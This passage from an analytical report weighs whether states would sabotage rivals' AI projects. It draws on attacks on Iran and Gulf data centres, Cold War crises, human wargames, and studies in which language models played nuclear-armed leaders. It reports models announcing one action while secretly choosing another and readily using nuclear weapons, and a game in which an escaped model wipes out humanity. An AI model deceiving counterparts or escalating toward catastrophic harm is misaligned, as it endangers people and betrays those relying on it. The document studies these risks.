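A state that could disable a rival's project might still hold back for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility. They cite the first Trump administration's declaration, in its 2018 review of nuclear policy, that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on a data centre would probably be even riskier than a cyberattack.

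Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that deterrence can work without a precise red line. But if fear of American retaliation has protected the power grid, it may also protect American data centres from China. Their example therefore supports MAIM's use of ambiguity, but it also makes China's half of the mutual threat that MAIM depends on less credible.

Doubts about whether an attack would work make this problem worse. Suppose China would lose 200 if an American project succeeded and thinks the chance of success is one in two. An attack certain to stop the project would spare China an average loss of 100, and if China lost 20 by attacking, it would come out 80 ahead. If it would lose 2,000 in a world war, it should attack only if the risk of causing one is below 4 per cent. If the attack had only an even chance of stopping the project, that limit would fall to 1.5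 per cent. So the target has less to fear from an unreliable weapon, and the owner is less likely to use it.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a state could still hit back after an attack by advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by pre-emption, not retaliation. They also point out that MAD has succeeded even though its assumptions, including rational leaders and secure arsenals, have been strained in practice. The point about pre-emption fairly addresses what the saboteur needs, but it doesn't remove the saboteur's fear of what the victim will do.

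If governments come to accept sabotage as self-defence, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, that might win over the attacker's allies and perhaps some of the victim's. The victim would be much harder to persuade, because its leaders would have approved the project and would be under pressure at home to respond.

An anonymous attack would be safer for the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney warn that AI could imitate another country's communications and coding style, leaving the victim unsure whom to punish. A developer would lose just as much if it never learned who attacked it, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that deterrence doesn't need attribution. But MAIM asks governments to tell each other in advance which projects they would sabotage, so a government that had done this would be the first suspect, whatever evidence its hackers left.

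The victim can also strengthen its own deterrent. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation for sabotage, protect its AI projects and hide their progress. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines. Beijing's threat to attack would be much less effective if it believed the commitment. Otherwise, the United States might have to choose between abandoning its promise and starting a war over a data centre.

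### Attacks on Iran's nuclear programme

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, so the results of those efforts are useful evidence. Stuxnet was a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially admitted it. By MIRI's account, it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. Iran removed about 1,000 machines in late 2009 and early 2010 and replaced them within months.

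Some American officials thought Stuxnet had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, while sceptics pointed out that Iran's production of enriched uranium kept rising. The officials' estimate could be right even though Stuxnet damaged only a small share of the machines, because engineers who distrust their equipment lose time looking for faults. Sabotage of AI research could have a similar effect.

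Iran then built up its own force of hackers. American officials blamed Iran for attacks that disrupted American banks' websites between 2011 and 2013, and for a 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. The secrecy around Stuxnet may have helped to avoid a war, but Iran still had suspects.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States openly attacked Iran's nuclear program. Israel began bombing nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists on 13 June. On 22 June the United States dropped 14 of its largest conventional bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and fired cruise missiles at a nuclear complex near Isfahan. The strikes did severe damage, but an early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed the program by a few months. The Pentagon later put the delay at one to two years.

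Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel during the fighting, but it responded directly to the United States with a much more limited missile attack, on an American air base in Qatar, which it had signalled in advance. It also suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

This history offers some support for MAIM. States attacked a project they feared, more than once, and Iran had still not built a nuclear weapon 15 years after Stuxnet, although a 2015 agreement limiting its programme accounts for part of the delay. But the attacks did not persuade Iran to give up enrichment, and the 2025 strikes made its programme harder to monitor. If an attack on an AI project also ended inspections, the attacker would know less about whether the project had resumed.

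### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf and Iran

By March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again, and this time data centres were among the targets. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Another strike landed near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure.

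AWS divides each region into zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so that the region can keep running if one fails. The drones disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the failures disrupted three large banks, two payments firms and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as localised and limited compared with earlier AWS software failures that caused outages around the world.

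Iran lost computing facilities too. On 11 March a strike hit the Tehran data centre of Bank Sepah, the state-owned bank that pays much of the Iranian military. The Jerusalem Post reported that the bank would probably be unable to pay salaries for a period. Reuters' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026) reported the same day that Iran blamed the United States and Israel and threatened banks linked to them.

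On 6 April 2026 an airstrike hit the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology, also in Tehran. The university's president blamed the United States and Israel and said the strike had destroyed servers and decades of research data. A professor there told AP that all the university's web services were down. The centre supported Iran's AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026), so of all these targets it came closest to being a national AI project. But Iran was not a contender in the race for superintelligence, and Israel said it attacked universities because they contained military infrastructure.

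AWS suffered its worst damage in Bahrain. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that another Iranian strike hit an Amazon facility there in early April, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American technology companies. A second zone failed that month, and the whole AWS region went offline.

Iran attacked Amazon's Bahraini sites again when fighting with the United States resumed in July. ICT Business, citing the conflict monitor ACLED, reports two strikes on the Askar site, on 18 and 21 July, and one on the Zallaq site on 24 July. The Revolutionary Guards described the attack they claimed on 21 July as retaliation for an American strike on a construction site at Darkhovin, where Iran had been building a nuclear power station, according to Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). OODA Loop's *Amazon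 Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* reports that satellite images support Iran's claims to have damaged both sites.

The damage has lasted much longer than an ordinary outage. On 30 April, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected recovery to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September, AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) quotes the company as promising its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. More than six months after the first strikes, one of the world's richest companies had not fully restored either region, although the continuing war must have made repairs harder.

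Most customers lost less than AWS did, because they had moved their work to other regions before Bahrain went offline. A company training a frontier model might find this harder. It could copy its files abroad in advance, but it would also need thousands of spare chips. A developer already using nearly all the chips it can get would have to take them from other work.

The attacks also showed that good air defences may not be enough. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) reports that the Gulf states stopped about 93 per cent of Iran's ballistic missiles and 95 per cent of its drones up to 6 May, and concludes that defending data centres is feasible. But 253 of the 5,208 drones still got through. If each drone has a 5 per cent chance of reaching its target, sending 20 against one site gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one hit. Drones cost very little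 compared with a large data centre, so an attacker can afford to send many.

The attacks did much less to change other governments' behaviour. RUSI thinks Iran wanted to re-establish deterrence by harming the United States and its Gulf allies. By July Iran had clearly shown that it could and would hit American-owned data centres, yet the United States kept bombing Iran. The penalty fell mainly on Amazon, its insurers and its customers in the Gulf, and was probably too small to affect a decision in Washington about a war. In MIRI's terms, Iran had met the conditions of capability and will but had not made the penalty large enough.

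The Gulf states did not give up their AI plans either. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in May that his country was "doubling down" on American technology. But in September Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported that the UAE was considering a different design for one of its largest AI projects, which might include dispersing the buildings, putting some of them underground and making them resistant to blasts. This is discouraging for MAIM because the attacks encouraged their target to protect its AI projects rather than scale them back, and that protection would make later threats less effective.

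None of these attacks on nuclear sites or data centres tests MAIM's central claim. Nobody attacked a frontier training project, so the cases cannot show how long one would take to recover or what its owner would sacrifice to continue. No nuclear power attacked another's territory, either. Iran had no nuclear weapons to answer American bombing with, and the American property it attacked was in countries without nuclear weapons. The cases are good evidence that data centres are vulnerable, but they provide very little evidence about whether China would risk bombing one in Virginia.

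### Signs that governments take the threat seriously

The clearest official threat against AI infrastructure so far has come from Iran. In an interview reported on 30 November 2026, Mohsen Rezaei, head of its Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack American-linked data centres in the Middle East if the United States struck Iran again. He warned that this could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). Rezaei evidently believes that Americans have now invested enough in AI for the threat to matter. But he wants to prevent air strikes and has not asked anyone to stop developing AI, so even if the threat works, it will not show that states can deter a bid for superintelligence.

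Think tanks that advise the US government are now considering the idea of stopping a rival's AI project. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to prevent China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops it first. These are proposals for planning and do not amount to a threat, and the first implies that Washington has not yet decided when or how it would intervene. CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance.

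A threat to steal a rival's AI may be more credible than a threat of destruction, because theft disables nothing and governments already expect each other to spy. But theft would not reduce the risk of the rival losing control of its AI, and it would give a second government a copy of the same dangerous system.

Other evidence suggests that official attention is patchy. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, spoke to many senior officials around the world for a study of critical infrastructure, including data centres. He found that "basically no one" was thinking about the risks systematically (Jeremy Kahn, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Fortune, 2026). In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that data centres in the Middle East may need missile defences. Both made these comments in March, before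 most of the attacks on Bahrain.

Chinese intentions are harder to judge. Hendrycks and Khoja think Americans should assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American analysts do. They add that military hackers need no special reason to prepare attacks on a rival's data centres, because that is their job. But if Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, as Mazarr reports, their government has little reason to risk a war. Yang and Zhang's October 2026 article also argues for restraint in cyberattacks, which is quite different from warning that China would attack American AI projects.

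MIRI asks why states, beyond restricting exports, have not already threatened or sabotaged each other's AI projects. They may have done so in secret, or they may not yet think any project is dangerous enough to justify it. A Chinese threat would be more credible if China privately warned Washington about a particular kind of project, especially if American allies shared the concern. It would be less credible if American companies spread their research over more sites or kept spare chips, or if the United States clearly promised to retaliate.

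A threat to attack data centres is also easier to believe if they are outside the United States, because an attack there would be less likely to lead to nuclear war than one on American soil. The largest AI facility outside the United States would be the UAE campus that American companies are helping to build. But if those companies use overseas sites mainly to serve customers and keep their most advanced research at home, an attack would cost them a great deal of money while barely slowing the project that frightened China.

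## Do vulnerable rivals hold back? Nuclear crises and simulations

No nuclear power has yet had to decide whether to attack another's AI project. The nearest evidence about what leaders would do comes from nuclear crises and from simulations in which people or AI models play governments. If escalation dominance works, the side with an advantage should be able to use it to win, whereas if mutual vulnerability matters most, an advantage should count for little once each side can do the other terrible harm.

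### Superior arsenals and crisis outcomes

In 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies in the same issue that seem to contradict each other. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig examined 20 crises up to 2001 between nuclear-armed states. Some crises involved more than two such states, so he had 26 pairs of opponents, and he looked at each pair from both sides, for 52 observations. The state with more warheads achieved its basic goals in 14 of the 26 cases (54 per cent), and the state with fewer did so in 4 (15 per cent). The relationship held when he controlled for conventional military strength and other differences.

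Kroenig accepts Schelling's picture of a crisis as a competition in risk-taking. He argues that a state with a larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it will run a greater risk of one before it backs down.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 demands that states made of other states and backed with threats of force between 1918 and 2001. Nuclear-armed states got what they demanded about 20 per cent of the time, and other states about 32 per cent. After allowing for other influences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons made no clear difference. They think this is because nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory and using them would do the user great political damage.

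| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Crises between nuclear-armed states | Military threats by states of all kinds |
| Comparison | The larger nuclear arsenal against the smaller | States with nuclear weapons against states without |
| Success | A state achieves its basic goals, which may include keeping what it has | The target gives in to the demand |
| Success rates | 54% against 15% | 20% against 32% |

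Both results could be right, because nuclear superiority might help a state keep what it has without helping it take anything new. Suppose a state with a small arsenal demands that a state with a large one leave a disputed city, the second state refuses, and the crisis fades. Kroenig would count this as a victory for the state with the larger arsenal, while Sechser and Fuhrmann would count it as a failed threat by a nuclear power.

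MAIM could require both kinds of threat. China would be trying to deter the United States if it warned it not to begin fully automated AI research. But if an American company had already begun, China would have to compel it to stop. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that such demands have a poor record, even when the state making them has nuclear weapons.

### Cuba in 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the most famous of Kroenig's cases, and both schools cite it as evidence. In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. By Robert McNamara's later count, the United States had about 5,000 strategic nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 300. The United States also had overwhelming conventional forces nearby. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted air strikes. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles,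 and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed.

So the stronger side pressed its advantage and largely won. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued during the crisis that American strategic superiority was a reason not to be timid. But twenty years later McNamara, Bundy and four other members of Kennedy's administration wrote that the crisis showed "not the significance but the insignificance of nuclear superiority". In their view, America's conventional strength around Cuba decided the outcome, and nobody in the White House thought a 17-to-1 lead made nuclear war acceptable. Kennedy said on the first day of discussions that the Soviets already had enough to blow up the United States.

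Kennedy's behaviour fits that remark. He promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey, concessions he would hardly have needed to make if nuclear superiority had made him confident. The Soviet Union did not yet have a secure second strike, but even a modest chance of losing a few cities seems to have restrained him.

Neither leader fully controlled the danger. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without Moscow's approval. American warships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Soviet troops on the island also had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, unknown to American leaders, and might have used them against the invasion the Joint Chiefs were preparing. These events fit Schelling's account of risk better than Kahn's account of advantage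 on each rung of the escalation ladder.

American superiority also helped cause the crisis. Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba, but he also wanted to narrow the missile gap quickly. Medium-range missiles in Cuba could reach American cities, which few missiles based in the Soviet Union could do. A large lead in an AI race may likewise lead a rival to gamble, even if the leader wins the confrontation that follows.

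### China's nuclear programme

American officials faced a different choice over China, which had no nuclear weapons. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). Kennedy considered a Chinese bomb a grave danger. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. Officials went on to study air strikes, covert sabotage and a raid by commandos from Taiwan.

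In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that attacking China's nuclear facilities was not worth the risk. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to make little difference to the military balance, because China would fear American retaliation if it used the weapons. He also thought an attack might miss facilities American intelligence had not found, and would probably only delay China's program. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They kept open the possibility of joint action with the Soviet Union, and of striking the nuclear sites if a war with China began for some other reason. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

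The doubts about intelligence were justified. According to an official estimate in August, a test was unlikely before the end of the year. American analysts also expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium.

This case is the closest historical parallel to an attack on a rival's AI project, and the United States, the stronger side, held back. Mutual nuclear vulnerability cannot explain its restraint, because China could not retaliate against American cities. Officials seem to have been influenced more by the low value they placed on stopping China and the poor prospects of doing so for long. If they had believed that the first Chinese bomb would let Beijing disarm the United States, they might have decided differently based on the same uncertain intelligence.

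### What twenty crises can support

Kroenig's result is suggestive, but chance could explain it if historians classified a few of the crises differently. The side with the larger arsenal had 14 of the 18 victories in his data. If each side had been equally likely to win, whatever its arsenal, the chance of the superior side winning at least 14 would be about 1.5 per cent. If historians moved three of those victories to the other side, the superior side would have 11, and the chance of at least that many would be 24 per cent. This simple calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats every pair as independent when several may belong to one crisis.

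Classifying the outcome of a crisis involves judgement, and a historian who gave great weight to the missiles in Turkey might call Cuba a compromise. The states in the data also chose to enter these crises. If weaker states usually avoid confrontations they expect to lose, the weaker states in the data are unusual, and their record may be a poor guide to how other pairs of states would behave.

The absence of nuclear war is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If each of the 20 crises had carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all of them without any would have been about 12 per cent. At 5 per cent per crisis, it would have been about 36 per cent, and at 1 per cent, about 82 per cent. The record therefore makes a very high risk unlikely, but it is consistent with either a low risk or a larger one that was avoided by luck.

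### RAND's exercises with human players

Games let researchers study decisions about AI that no government has yet faced. RAND has run a series called "Day After AGI". Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year, with players from government, research and industry. Each session lasts two hours and is meant to prepare people for a crisis, not to predict one.

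*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants advised the American president, guided by someone playing the national security adviser. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked the government for help.

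Many participants wanted to speed up American AI development, often through more investment and looser energy regulation, and some proposed giving AI companies access to classified data. They disagreed about measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage took such measures more seriously and wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about AI escaping control favoured hindering China or speeding up the United States. Those who worried more about AI escaping control were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

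RAND's summary of the sessions does not report how many people took each position, so it cannot show whether participants usually preferred racing to talking. It does show that people given the same facts about China recommended different policies because they disagreed about what AGI would do.

A companion scenario, Cyber Surprise, came closer to presenting players with a choice about sabotage. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions in 2025 in which RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior national security officials played the president's cabinet-level security advisers. They learned that China had built an AI system that was repairing flaws in Chinese software at unprecedented speed, so American spies were losing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American factories, banks and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffered crippling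 disruption before a typhoon. China was the leading suspect, but a third party or an AI system outside its operators' control could also have been responsible.

Many participants argued for sabotaging the Chinese system, or for using the remaining American access before it disappeared. Some suggested stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it", although they knew that China might retaliate and felt they had little reliable information about either country's AI.

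The first alarming event in this scenario was a defensive one, China's repair of its own software. This supports the concern that a rival may attack while new defences are being built. But cyberattacks on the United States followed, and participants may have been reacting mostly to those. A session in which China made the repairs but attacked nobody would help separate the two causes.

Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise share a more basic limit. In both, the players all advised the American government, and China's actions were scripted. The exercises can show what Americans might recommend, but not whether two vulnerable rivals would restrain each other. Players who recommended a dangerous policy also did not have to live with China's response or answer to voters.

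RAND designed a newer game, Breakwater, to study preventive attacks directly. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game is meant to explore when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI, how their beliefs about the timing of AGI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more stable. The paper offers initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, which are too preliminary to estimate how often governments would choose sabotage.

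The game could become very useful if RAND repeated it while changing one condition at a time. For example, some groups could be told that AGI was a year away and others that it was ten years away. If players attacked much more often in the first case, that would support the fear that vulnerability becomes less stable as AGI approaches. Varying how much damage the victim could do in retaliation would test deterrence even more directly.

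### The Intelligence Rising series

Researchers connected with Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University began developing Intelligence Rising, the longest-running of these games, in 2018. It usually has four teams, which represent the United States, China and AI companies. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. Unlike the RAND advisers, the players compete against other people, who can surprise them.

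Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. They report these patterns:

- **Espionage:** players used cyber operations widely. The theft of models or algorithms was among the most common events in all the games.
- **Racing:** companies told governments that they cared about safety but often gave it low priority in private.
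- **Force:** companies usually sided with their own governments, and the losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. Players also sometimes used force earlier, mostly over Taiwan.
- **Talks:** cooperation was difficult and usually needed governments to impose it on companies. Even after players agreed to slow down, deception was common.

The pattern of force is the most relevant to MAIM. The losing side in these games resorted to force, as Hendrycks and colleagues predict. However, the prospect of attack evidently did not deter the leaders from racing. Teams also often reached transformative AI at about the same time, leaving several powers and no monopoly.

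The evidence is no more precise than "often." The findings come from structured interviews in which the three senior facilitators recalled the games, and they did not tally each team's moves. Axios writes that governments falling behind "sometimes" turn to military action. The difference could be large, and dramatic endings are easier to remember than uneventful games.

A game's rules also influence its results. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. Both sides kept racing and spent nothing on safety research. One eventually released a model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model escaped and wiped out humanity. According to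 TIME, the organisers built the game around their own beliefs that powerful AI will probably arrive soon and be dangerous. They wanted to give the players a sense of urgency, and they admit that the game is a flawed way to predict the future.

The facilitators changed their minds too, becoming more worried about a direct war over AI and more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement guaranteed the independence of Western states. The second change suggests they saw fear of subjugation, more than the wish to be first, as a main obstacle to restraint.

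The US government has run similar exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that starting in 2022, officials met in the White House Situation Room to play out American and Chinese moves in an AI race. The details are classified, so outsiders cannot know whether officials with real crisis experience behaved more cautiously than the players in Paris.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

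AI models can play many more games than people can, and researchers can read their written reasoning. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three.

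Each turn, both players announced an intended action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from what they had announced. They chose from 30 options adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The computer occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and the opponent could not tell when this happened.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule intensified attacks that were already extreme. The models never chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when losing badly.

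Payne found that opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear moves, and only 18 per cent of the time once a player had used tactical weapons. These figures are hard to interpret without the rate of de-escalation after milder moves. If opponents backed down 10 per cent of the time after a conventional attack, for example, nuclear moves would have had some effect, even though they usually failed.

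GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against the other models, and often wrongly predicted that its opponents would show restraint. With a deadline it won 75 per cent of its games, sometimes by escalating suddenly just before time ran out, after its opponents had learned to predict caution. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. Even so, the result matters for an AI race, because a government may come to believe that it has only a few months left to act.

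Payne also concludes that credible threats can embolden a rival instead of restraining it. His main evidence is three games in which each model played itself.

| Players | Did each side find the other credible? | First nuclear move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | Yes | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | Yes | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | No | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

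The two Claudes believed each other's threats and still escalated quickly. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also believed each other, but they went no further than nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The Geminis, which did not trust each other's signals, made the earliest nuclear move. The games used different scenarios as well as different models. They show that credible threats do not guarantee restraint, but they give little reason to think that credibility causes escalation.

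A narrower version of the claim has more support. GPT-5.2's opponents in the open-ended games considered it very credible, but they attacked because they believed it would hold back. It lost those games despite having more nuclear weapons, the reverse of Kroenig's pattern. A reputation for keeping one's word deters rivals only if they expect to be punished.

### Whether the game makes the models escalate

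Nobody has yet published an exact repetition of Payne's tournament with the latest models. The most informative later test comes from two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. They ran three versions of the crisis:

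1. The players set their own aims. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.
2. Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, which gave it a slight advantage. The players again avoided war, and this time there were no demonstrations.
3. Red received an explicit goal, to settle the dispute on its own terms. The players then used nuclear weapons.

Red did not exploit an advantage simply because it had one, but it did when given a goal. League and Dawson suggest that the goals set in a game may therefore cause more escalation than anything in the models themselves. Parts of Payne's design fit this explanation, since his games had winners and in one scenario he told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again.

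But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. They accept that they cannot tell which difference mattered, and propose running a few hundred games with one fixed model, changing the goals and the menu separately. They attribute a rival explanation to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, which is that models learn to escalate from training data full of writing about coercion and deterrence. More games with the same model would not settle whether that is right, because any bias from its training data would be present in every game.

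If the goal proves decisive, the result would apply to people too. A government that sets out to "win" an AI race may treat an outcome it could easily have accepted as a defeat.

### Comparing crises, people and models

| Evidence | What it offers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear crises | Choices by leaders who could have lost their countries | How leaders would respond to a rival's AI, or how often restraint fails |
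| Games with people | Human choices about AI, with experts and former officials among the players | How those people would behave if the losses were real |
| Games with AI models | Hundreds of repetitions in which a researcher can change one condition | How human leaders would decide |

All three kinds of evidence suggest that fear of ruin restrains the most extreme acts more than it restrains lesser pressure. Kennedy rejected an air strike but imposed a blockade. Human players constantly stole each other's models, and Payne's AI models used tactical nuclear weapons far more readily than they chose all-out war. For AI projects, this makes espionage and covert sabotage much more likely than missile strikes. But the level at which restraint begins varies widely. No state has used even a small nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so Payne's models are a poor guide to where people would stop.

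Desperation also appears in each. Khrushchev gambled on Cuba when he was far behind, losing teams in Intelligence Rising turned to force, and GPT-5.2 became most dangerous when a deadline approached. The important exception is the American decision not to attack China. American officials saw their chance to attack disappearing but let it go because they did not think a Chinese bomb would be decisive. Participants in Two Moonshots disagreed over much the same question, whether AGI would be decisive.

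The evidence conflicts on whether an advantage in weapons helps. It helped in the crises Kroenig studied but not for GPT-5.2 in the open-ended games, and Red's extra weapons changed little until Red had a goal to pursue. Such an advantage may matter mainly to a state that already wants to change something and believes its rival will give way.

Agreement between the games and the Cold War record is also weaker confirmation than it looks. Game designers learned from Kahn and Schelling, many of the human players know the same history, and AI models are trained on large amounts of text about it. When the games turn out as Cold War theory predicts, the results may partly reflect what the designers, players and models learned from that theory.
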